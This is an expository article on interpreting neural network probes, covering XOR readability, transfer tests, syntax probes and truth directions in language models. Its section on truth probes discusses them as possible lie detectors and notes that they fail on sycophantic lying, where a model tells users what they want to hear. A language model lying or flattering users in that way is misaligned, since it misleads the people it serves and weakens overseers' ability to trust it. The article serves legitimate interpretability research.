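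The result also depends on which variables the researcher chooses and how they are encoded as numbers. In two of six comparisons between trained and untrained networks, recoding variables such as angles changed which network scored higher. Within the DINOv3 family, forward R² rose with model size from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger models may represent more things besides the positions of people and animals. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against treating reverse predictivity as a measure of model quality.

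### Reading the XOR of unrelated features

Random networks clearly have no direction set aside for the variable. Probes can also read variables that a trained language model has no obvious reason to store. *Compressed Computation* tries to explain one such finding by Sam Marks, from 2024 experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 5,120 numbers in each activation vector.

Marks used 3,000 statements placing a city in a country, half of them negated. He put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others, and recorded the activations at the final full stop in layer 14. Linear probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of the two (whether exactly one was true) with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, though the model has no obvious use for it. The result was the same for random text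 followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

If the four combinations of two features are equally common, a linear probe for XOR has a baseline of 75%, not 50%. A probe can reach 75% using only the directions for the two original features. It predicts "exactly one" whenever at least one feature is present, and is wrong only when both are. No linear probe on code A can do better, so only a score above 75% is evidence that the activations contain more than those two directions.

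In a further test, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the statements without negation. This prevents a linear probe from reading "not", but a probe could still read the XOR of "not" with "Alice". Code B would behave the same way, because subtracting the average for each value of b turns (a, b, ab) into (a, 0, ab), from which a linear probe can read a and ab but not b.

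To check whether any network this wide would make the XOR readable by chance, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's weight matrices and repeated the experiment. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", because a given word still had the same input vector every time. The probe for their XOR did no better than 75%, so in this case the XOR's readability depended on what the model had learned.

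Some probes for truth on the shuffled model scored well below 50% because of how the data was split. True and false statements about each country were balanced in the full dataset, so if the training part contained more true statements about India, the test part contained more false ones. A probe that had learned to associate India with truth was then wrong more often than right. Rerunning the test of word features with 10,000 texts avoided such low scores.

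Other researchers had less success reproducing the XOR result. One combined the "Alice" label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different language model. Probes classified each feature with more than 90% accuracy but never exceeded 75% on the XOR in any layer. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, another group exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. The effect is therefore not universal and may depend on the model or the choice of features.

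### Why a network might make XORs readable

One explanation is interference between features. Attention heads in a transformer copy information between tokens, and each has a limited amount of attention to distribute. A head that helps copy two features may contribute less to each when both are present. The representation of one feature then depends slightly on whether the other is present. If this effect is consistent, a probe can use it to read the XOR of the two features, even though no part of the network is dedicated to computing it.

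A second explanation is that the network computes a useful feature that also supplies the missing product. Suppose a and b are now 0 or 1, and the network has a feature for "both", which equals ab. The XOR is a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe can compute it from a, b and that feature. It is useful for a model to track whether someone's first name is Michael and their surname is Jordan, for example. For "Alice" and "not", though, the probe would have to combine many features that are each weakly related to the two occurring together. Marks gave this explanation the most weight but found it surprising that such a method could be almost perfectly accurate.

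Some XORs are useful in themselves. For example, the truth of a statement about which country a city is in is the XOR of whether it names the right country and whether it contains "not". In such cases, it isn't obvious which variables are basic and which are derived.

The third explanation compares the early layers to a reservoir computer, a fixed random network with a trained linear readout. Early layers have no information about which features later layers will use, so computing many combinations for later layers to draw on may help. If so, pruning the model or compressing it into a smaller one should remove XORs that the model never uses.

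The shuffled model's result is evidence against pure chance, but perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. Another small experiment passed bits through ten random layers. A linear probe could then read their XOR if the input had contained many copies of each bit, but not if each bit had appeared only once. Trained language models often store information redundantly, and shuffling the weights may remove that redundancy along with everything the model has learned.

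A network cannot make the XOR of every combination of its features linearly readable, because n features have about 2^n such XORs. Forster's theorem limits how few dimensions can separate a large set of labellings. If every combination of n bits can occur, the theorem implies that all their XORs can be linearly readable only if 2^(n/2) is at most the number of dimensions plus one. With 5,120 dimensions, n can be at most 24. A model with thousands of features must therefore leave most XORs of several features unreadable, though it might still make the XORs of many pairs readable.

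### Faint mixtures and strong ones

If XORs were as prominent as the features themselves, linear probes would often fail on new kinds of text. For example, a probe for a might be trained on the code (a, b, s·ab), where s is the strength of the product, using only inputs with b = 1. On these inputs a equals ab, so the probe uses both, with weights in the proportion 1 : 0 : s. Its score is a(1 + s²) when b is 1 but a(1 − s²) when b is −1. With s = 1, as in code B, the second score is always zero, so the probe does no better than chance. The second score is 60% as large as the first with s = 0.5, and 98% as large with s = 0.1.

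In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR of "not" and "Alice" seemed fainter than either feature alone. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. *Compressed Computation* suggests one reason for such a difference. In its small network, which learns to compute whether pairs of features are both present, the largest weight a probe needs is 4 for a single feature and about 13 for the XOR. Probes penalised for large weights therefore favour single features over XORs, which would explain why they often keep working when unrelated features change.

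Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, because a probe can score 100% on both the feature and the XOR. Limiting the probe's weights would reveal some of it.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists found the same problem in recordings from monkeys. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of several aspects of a task. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings made while monkeys remembered sequences of objects. The nonlinear mixtures made the population's activity high-dimensional, so a readout neuron could compute many more functions of the task's variables than it could from specialised cells. The number of dimensions collapsed in trials where the monkeys made mistakes, so the richness of the mixture was related to performance,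 even though it gave no single variable its own direction.

Rigotti and colleagues could also decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing the individual neurons' selectivity for it. If every neuron's average output is the same for both values of a variable, so is the average of any weighted sum of their outputs, and a single linear probe cannot separate the two values. Such information lies in the neurons' joint pattern, as it does for a in code C. Mixed selectivity can therefore support codes that are easy to decode with a linear probe as well as some that are impossible to decode that way.

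Mixtures may have a purpose unrelated to readouts. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that they protect information from noise, and looks for them in neural recordings from monkeys, using two unrelated features whose combination was of no use in the task. Code B shows how this protection could work. In code A, if noise flips the sign of one neuron's output, the result is a valid code for a different pair of bits. In code B, a single flip can be detected because the neuron for ab no longer agrees with the other two, so the pattern matches none of the four pairs. A probe could read the XOR perfectly from the ab neuron, even though the XOR would be there only to protect a and b.

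### What to add to accuracy

Premise 2 is false as it stands. A comparison with an untrained network is necessary but not sufficient, since the XOR in LLaMA-2-13B passes that check. Researchers should also run the same probe on combinations that the network has no apparent reason to store, such as the XOR of the target with an unrelated feature. If the probe reads those about as accurately as the target, with weights of similar size, its success is little evidence that the network represents the target in a special way.

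Reverse predictivity measures the size of a variable's contribution, but it cannot detect all dependence on other variables. For example, it gives the same result for code B, (a, b, ab), and a layer that stores three independent bits, (a, b, c). In both layers, the three neurons have equal variances and are uncorrelated, and a and b together predict two thirds of the total variance, which is also the ceiling. But changing a always moves the activations in the same way in the second layer, while in code B the movement also depends on b.

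To tell the two layers apart, the researcher can train a probe for a with b fixed at 1 and test it with b at −1. The probe stays accurate in the layer with independent bits but does no better than chance in the layer with code B. Premise 2 is much more plausible if it requires a linear reading that stays accurate when other variables take values absent from the training data. The researcher still has to choose which variables to change. Marks's probes for truth worked well on statements by "Bob" after training on statements by "Alice", but less well on negated statements after training on plain ones.

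## Whether the probe has found the variable it was trained for

Premise 3 is that a probe reads the variable its labels name. Training rewards a probe only for predicting the labels, so it will use anything in the activations that correlates with them. If every French text in a dataset is a recipe and every English text is a contract, a probe trained to detect French may detect food instead. It would still score well on held-out texts from the same dataset. It would also outperform a probe trained on a control task, because the activations for recipes differ from those for contracts.

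### Format, wording and length

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a common problem, in which a probe's training labels also match another variable. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks and gave them to the language model Qwen3-14B. LogiQA 2.0 represented deductive reasoning, the science questions of ARC-Challenge represented inductive reasoning, and αNLI, where the task is to pick the better explanation of two observations, represented abductive reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. But each type came from a single benchmark, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark learned from the same labels and also scored 100%.

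The researchers then used ridge regression to predict the activations, with the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response as inputs. They subtracted the predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explains the whole separation.

The test does not support so strong a conclusion. Benchmark and reasoning type are the same label here, so removing one removes the other. Regressing on the benchmark is close to subtracting each benchmark's average activation, and a linear probe can barely separate groups with the same average. Accuracy would therefore have collapsed even if the model had a direction that represented deduction very well. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version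 that removes only option count and response length to future work. The probe remained nearly perfect when they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options does not fully explain its accuracy. (Puzzlingly, the paper reports 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. It should get two thirds of the labels right, since two options always means αNLI.) The experiment does show that a perfect score on this dataset is no evidence of a variable for reasoning type. Testing for one would require problems that differ in reasoning but share a format and a subject.

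A cheaper check is the text-only classifier described earlier. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied it to several well-known probing results. Garg trained ordinary classifiers and regressions on surface descriptions of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences, and called their held-out score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. A probe's score then becomes

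(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the share of the gap that the probe closes. For the published language-model probes, Garg set the ceiling to 1.

| Property | Floor | Probe | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello square: black, white or empty (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
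| Othello square: mine, yours or empty (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Age group of a chatbot's user (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The ranges for places cover two sizes of Llama 2. Many New York entries contain a borough name or a number, and a regression on spelling does about as well as the probe. For Othello, the floor comes from a classifier that uses a record of who placed each disc but doesn't account for later flips. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" does clearly better than the floor.

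The user's age is a harder case because the conversations were role-plays written to reveal it. Garg concludes that the probe's accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. When the floor is high, the probe had an easy way to succeed but may have succeeded in another way, and a low floor rules out only correlates that a simple text classifier can detect.

### Training in one condition and testing in another

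To distinguish a variable from its correlate, researchers need inputs on which the two don't vary together. They can get these by testing the probe under new values of the other variables. A short calculation shows how the three codes differ.

Suppose a probe is trained to read a from examples that all have b = 1. Its direction is the average activation for a = 1 minus the average for a = −1, scaled down, and its cut-off is midway between the scores of those two averages. In code A, the training points are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the direction is (1, 0) and the cut-off is 0. The test points with b = −1 are (1, −1) and (−1, −1). They score 1 and −1, so the probe reads a correctly for both.

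In code B, the direction is (1, 0, 1), so the product cancels a when b is −1 and both test points score 0.

| Code | Direction learned with b = 1 | Score for a = 1, b = −1 | Score for a = −1, b = −1 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (a, b) | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| B: (a, b, ab) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 50% (chance) |
| C: (b, ab) | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0% |

All three probes are perfectly accurate on their training condition. The probe on code C has found the product ab, which equals a when b is 1 and −a when b is −1. Accuracy far below chance therefore shows that the probe has found a correlate whose relation to the label has reversed.

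A probe can fail to transfer even when a common direction exists. In code B, the direction (1, 0, 0) gives the value of a for every value of b. But training only on examples with b = 1 doesn't favor this direction, because the third neuron predicts the label as well as the first. If the researcher adds examples with b = −1, the probe will learn to ignore the third neuron. However, success after training on both conditions is weaker evidence of a separate variable than successful transfer, because a probe on the lookup table would also succeed.

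A probe's cut-off can fail in a new condition even when its direction still separates the classes. In the additive code a(1, 0) + b(1.2, 1.6), the classes a = 1 and a = −1 score 2.2 and 0.2 along (1, 0) when b = 1, so the cut-off is 1.2. When b = −1, they score −0.2 and −2.2. Both scores are below the cut-off, so accuracy is 50% even though the ranking is perfect. Reporting AUROC, or first subtracting each condition's average activation, avoids this mistake.

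Inputs in the new condition may also contain less information about the variable. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, as in a meta-analysis, and probed them for the studies' combined precision. When measurement noise dominated the data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, the highest R² any method could achieve from the inputs, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop was not evidence that the network's encoding had deteriorated.

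### Cross-condition generalisation in the brain

Neuroscientists use the same test on recordings from animals. *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi et al., 2020) calls the result cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP. The test applies to a task with several conditions and a variable that splits them into two groups. Researchers leave out at least one condition from each group, train a linear decoder on the rest, and test it on the conditions they left out. CCGP is the average accuracy over the different choices of what to leave out. An ordinary decoding score instead measures accuracy on new trials of the conditions the decoder was trained on.

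Their parallelism score measures the geometry behind CCGP. They pair each condition in one group with a condition in the other and take the difference between the two conditions' average activity vectors. The score is the average cosine of the angles between these difference vectors, using the pairing that gives the highest average. For the variable a in the three codes, the score equals the α of Yang and colleagues.

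A population of neurons could make one variable transfer perfectly by discarding everything else. Code A holds two variables, and each transfers across the values of the other. An earlier abstract of the work, published with the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), reports codes with this kind of geometry in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys. The monkeys were doing a serial reversal-learning task, in which learned associations repeatedly switch. A simulated multilayer network trained by backpropagation developed similar codes, so separate variables can arise from learning a task.

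The test can also give the result seen in code C. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* trained a decoder to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right while the person pursued prey. When applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen, the decoder was right 73% of the time. For the unchosen prey, it was right only 32% of the time, significantly below chance. The paper counts both results as generalisation, which is fair in the sense that an inverted reading still carries information. But a neuron with fixed weights would read the unchosen prey's position backwards, so the result is evidence against a single position variable shared by all agents.

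*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* uses points on a ring to illustrate what makes transfer fail. A classifier is trained to separate the top of the ring from the bottom using only the left half. It also works on the right half if the ring lies flat in a plane, but it works less well if the ring bends through further dimensions. In the study's recordings, high-frequency stimulation raised the number of dimensions that cortical activity occupied, and generalisation got worse.

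### Probes for truth

Researchers' longest-running debate over premise 3 is about truth. A probe that could detect whether a language model represents a statement as true might serve as a lie detector. By early 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained a probe for this purpose on labelled statements, and Burns and colleagues had found a way to train one without labels, using pairs of opposite statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) evaluated both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed, for example, on statements containing "not". The tests used LLaMA 30b, according to Levinstein and Herrmann's summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

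Levinstein and Herrmann also argued on conceptual grounds that methods of this kind are unlikely to find language models' beliefs, even if the models have them. One reason is that truth overlaps with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify, and a probe may detect one of these instead of truth.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets to separate truth from one obvious correlate, the probability of the text. They used simple, templated statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Among plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after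 "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects probable text should therefore fail on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark trained such probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. The probes were accurate on some datasets, including the Spanish words, but did worse than chance on others, especially where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

Probes trained on truth did much better. After training only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", they were more than 95% accurate on Spanish words in the two larger models. Garg's baseline, a classifier that sees only the wording, gets 49% on Spanish words after training on the same comparisons, so wording is unlikely to explain the probes' accuracy there. The baseline gets 97% to 99% on the number comparisons, so a probe's accuracy on those is poor evidence that it has found truth.

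Probes trained only on "larger than" comparisons and tested on "smaller than" comparisons were 7% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter one. A probe that had learned only whether the first number was larger would score 0%, so the smaller model's probe had evidently learned something close to that.

### What negation does to a truth probe

The three codes help explain these failures. Let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. For statements about cities, the product ab is then 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 otherwise, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent this "close association" as well as truth.

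Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled both at once. In their account, the activation vector for a statement is approximately

μ + a·t_G + ab·t_P,

where μ is the average for statements on that topic with that polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. Suppose the two are orthogonal and have lengths g and p. A probe trained on plain statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. With μ subtracted, it gives plain statements the score a(g² + p²) and negated ones the score a(g² − p²). If p is larger than g, it classifies negated statements backwards. If the training data include both kinds, a probe can learn t_G alone.

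This answers the empirical part of Levinstein and Herrmann's challenge. *Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Its classifier was 94% accurate at telling simple true statements from false ones and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer at a time, and how well a probe generalizes depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but high in the middle layers.

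The formula predicts this pattern from the sizes of the two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. If we treat these shares as p² and g², the score on negated statements is negative, and the parallelism score is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or about −0.6. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, the shares were about equal, so the parallelism score is about zero. By the middle layers, t_G was larger than t_P. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. Plain and negated statements separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and then in the same direction in later layers.

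Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. The result for the early layers matters more for premise 3. At layer 7, a probe trained on truth labels had an almost perfect held-out score but was mostly detecting whether the city and country belonged together. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) infer from the work of Bürger and colleagues that a model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle steps. The evidence supports this better for the middle steps than for the early ones.

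### How general the truth direction is

Later work has tested transfer beyond negation. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in later layers when a statement required counting over several cities or doing arithmetic, and that probes generalised worse as the number of steps grew. Asking the model to judge correctness changed the directions the probes found and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

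*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). Probes trained in one domain worked well in most others. They failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and on a second type that the paper calls "expectation-inverted". The angle between two probes, adjusted for the spread of the activations in each direction, almost perfectly predicted how well one would work in the other's domain (R² = 0.98). Training on all domains at once restored good performance, so the paper concludes that general truth directions exist alongside more specific ones.

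A general direction in this sense may still be like (1, 0, 0) in code B, or like the weighted sum that reads a from the lookup table. It reads truth in every domain it was trained on, but a probe trained in one domain won't necessarily find it. Stronger evidence would come from training a direction on many domains and testing it on a type of lie absent from all of them. Training a language model to be a chatbot also moved sycophantic lying further from the other types, so a detector built on factual statements may be least reliable on lies that people especially want to catch.

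The general direction separates true from false well for ordinary factual statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fits t_G once on Qwen3-32B, using the method of Bürger and colleagues, and finds an AUROC of 1.0 within plain statements and within negated ones. It then freezes the direction and applies it to 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00. But at a threshold that classified 1% of false statements as true, the direction recognised only half of the true ones in the median model.

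Some evidence also suggests that truth directions are more than accidents of one training run. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measures a separate axis for each category of fact in 14 models from six families. The arrangement of the axes relative to one another was similar to some degree in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correcting for measurement reliability. The arrangement was absent at the embedding layer, before any processing. Yao and colleagues wanted this kind of repetition across models before treating angles as more than facts about a single network. The results also suggest that the categories do not all share one truth axis.

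Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why a model would encode truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false, so distinguishing the two helps the model predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false linearly only much later.

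In such data, truth coincides with another useful variable, the reliability of the surrounding text, so the conceptual objection still stands. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using their simple, uncontroversial statements. A transfer test could separate them only by using statements for which these properties differ, such as popular misconceptions that the model has good evidence against.

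### The number three in digits and in fingers

In the truth studies, the conditions differed mainly in wording and topic. Images allow a more extreme test, because the same concept can appear in pictures with almost nothing else in common. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied 46 image models in *Do vision models know that three is three?* They showed the change from two to three in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and collections of dots.

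Pictures rarely differ only in number, so within each type of picture the researchers matched every "two" with a "three", minimizing the total distance between the paired activation vectors. They averaged the differences over the pairs to get a direction from two to three. They then measured the cosine of this direction with held-out differences from the same type of picture and with differences from another type, and compared both with a baseline from differences between randomly drawn pictures. They did the same for nine other concepts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the cosine was significantly above the baseline.

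| Change | Same type of picture | Different type of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Young to old | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Dog to horse | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All ten concepts | 99.1 | 52.2 |

Directions found on one kind of image also worked on another when the visual cue stayed the same. For example, a horse has much the same shape in a sketch as in a photograph, and wrinkles indicate age on a hand as well as on a face. Three spheres and a handwritten 3 share no such cue, so a direction that worked for both would have to represent the number itself.

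For the change from two to three, 8 of the 12 transfers between types of picture were indistinguishable from the baseline in a vision transformer trained on labelled images, but none were in CLIP. However, a cosine only had to exceed the baseline to count as distinguishable. In CLIP, the cosines were between 0.51 and 0.74 within one type of picture and between 0.08 and 0.29 across types, so the directions for "one more" in fingers and in spheres are related but far from identical. The pictures in a matched pair may also differ in ways other than number.

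Across the 46 models, those with stronger directions within each type of picture also tended to have better alignment between types (a rank correlation of 0.68 for number). Better alignment correlated with higher accuracy when the researchers used a direction from one type of picture as a probe on another (0.77). Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for the common pattern, in which a model has several directions for one concept, each valid for its own type of picture. A researcher who tested only handwritten digits would have found a direction from two to three in all 46 models.

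## Probing for a whole structure: syntax trees

A part-of-speech probe predicts one label from one activation vector. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the distances between the activation vectors of a sentence's words reproduce its grammatical tree. Such a match would constrain the geometry of the code much more than a boundary between nouns and verbs does.

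### Trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. The one exception is the root, usually the main verb, which has no head. In "Dogs chase small cats", the root is "chase", "dogs" and "cats" depend on it, and "small" depends on "cats", the noun it describes.

The path distance between two words is the number of links between them in the tree, and a word's depth is its distance from the root. "Dogs" and "small" are three links apart, and "small" has a depth of 2. Words that are far apart on the page can be close in the tree. The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one out of food, and "was" is closer to "chef" than to "store" in the tree.

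Two words are linked exactly when the path distance between them is 1, so the distances determine the links. Depth is also needed to find the direction of each link, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. A researcher can therefore look for a tree by looking for its distances and depths.

### The structural probe

Activation vectors hold much besides grammar, so Hewitt and Manning did not expect the raw distances between them to match the tree. They looked for a matrix B such that

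‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j),

where h_i and h_j are the activation vectors of two words in a sentence and d(i, j) is their path distance. Multiplying a vector by B gives its dot products with the rows of B. Training minimises the average, over all training sentences, of

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|,

where n is the number of words in the sentence and the sum runs over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating. A second matrix, trained separately, makes ‖Bh_i‖² match the depth of word i. The same two matrices have to work for every sentence.

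In the invented example below, a layer has four neurons. The first three place the words according to the tree, and the fourth outputs 3 for animals and 0 for other words. B keeps the first three outputs and drops the fourth.

| Word | Activation vector h | Bh | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| chase | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| small | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
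| cats | (0, 1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

For "dogs" and "small", B(h_i − h_j) is (1, −1, −1), and its squared length is 3, which is the path distance. The other five pairs match too. The squared lengths of the vectors Bh also equal the depths, so here one matrix gives both distances and depths.

The distances can be turned into a tree by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. This produces the minimum spanning tree, which is the correct tree when the distances are computed with B. Without B, the fourth neuron puts "dogs" close to "cats" and "chase" close to "small", each pair at a squared distance of 2, while each correct link has a squared distance of 10. Only one of the resulting tree's three links is correct.

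If B dropped the third neuron as well, "small" and "cats" would be at the same point, and three of the six distances would be too short by 1. Counting each pair in both orders, the loss for the sentence would be 6/16, or 0.375. "Small" and "cats" would also be equally far from "chase", so whether the tree was correct would depend on how the researcher broke the tie.

Squaring the distances matters because ordinary distances cannot match the number of links in every tree. If a verb had three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the others, the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of them, which is impossible. In the example, each link has its own direction at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked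 better in practice, and left the reason open.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection with grammatical annotations. The correlations in the table are rank correlations, which compare the order of the predicted distances or depths with the true order.

| Representation | Links recovered (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
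|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random layer on ELMo word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
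| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Nearly half the links join neighbouring words, so the simple chain already does fairly well. The random layer is the same size as a trained ELMo layer and reaches 59.8%, but its trees differ from a chain mostly in simple ways. Training therefore adds about 17 points in ELMo. These baselines serve the same purpose as control tasks do for labels on single words.

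Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of rows in B. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, about the same number for all three models, although the activation vectors had 768 or 1,024 entries. An exact fit needs a perpendicular direction for every link, so 64 rows could exactly fit sentences of up to 65 words. Recovering the links takes fewer rows, since only the order of the distances matters.

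### Why one map for every sentence is stronger evidence

A lookup table can make a single label linearly readable, but there are too many possible trees for any layer to store them all this way. By Cayley's formula, n words can form n^(n−2) undirected trees, which is 125 for five words and more than 10³² for twenty-five. A single matrix that recovers most of the links in new sentences must therefore be using parts of the layer's encoding that recur across sentences.

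The probe must also get the distances between all pairs of words roughly right, and a 25-word sentence has 300 pairs. It uses the same few directions for every sentence, so each test sentence checks whether it transfers to new words and a new topic. Passing these tests makes a separate store of grammatical structure more plausible than accurate prediction of a single label would. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the space spanned by the rows of B the "syntactic subspace", and notes that it may use only part of the original representation.

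The remaining dimensions may still encode syntax, even though the probe stops improving at 64 rows. Suppose the four-neuron layer had three more neurons that repeated the outputs of the first three. B would still recover the tree perfectly from the first three, and a larger matrix would do no better, but the neurons that B ignored would also contain the whole tree. To rule this out, a researcher would have to remove the subspace and show that a new probe fails on what is left. The subspace may also carry information other than syntax, because nothing in the training requires its directions to be unaffected by word meaning.

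In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar probe to trees in a reasoning task. They gave language models small binary trees with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes. They then reduced the activations to their ten leading principal components and trained one map to predict the distance between nodes and one direction to predict depth. The distance probe transferred well from trees of depth 1 and 2 to trees of depth 3 and 4, but the depth probe transferred weakly, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. Keeping more than ten components improved the probes, so the ten did not hold all the information about the tree.

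In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) examined the overlap between grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". Removing the direction of this average from a new sentence's vector made that vector much less similar to the vectors of sentences with the same grammar. They also averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a direction for its meaning.

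Removing the direction for meaning hardly affected grammatical similarity, but removing the direction for grammar had a stronger effect on similarity of meaning. The directions that carry grammar therefore seem to carry some meaning as well. These averages depend on sequences of parts of speech rather than trees, so they do not test Hewitt and Manning's subspace directly.

### A different loss, and a different winner

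In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked whether probing for syntax needed a new kind of probe. They kept the matrix B but trained it with the loss of a standard parser, which is the total length of the true tree's links minus the total length of the minimum spanning tree. This loss is zero when the correct tree is the shortest one, even if other distances are wrong. In "Dogs chase small cats", it would be zero if linked words were 1 apart and all other pairs were 2 apart. The structural probe's loss would still be above zero, because "dogs" and "small" should be 3 apart.

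On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including 11.1 percentage points more in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer to measure the share of links recovered, because researchers understand that measure better, and argue that anyone who proposes a new one must justify it.

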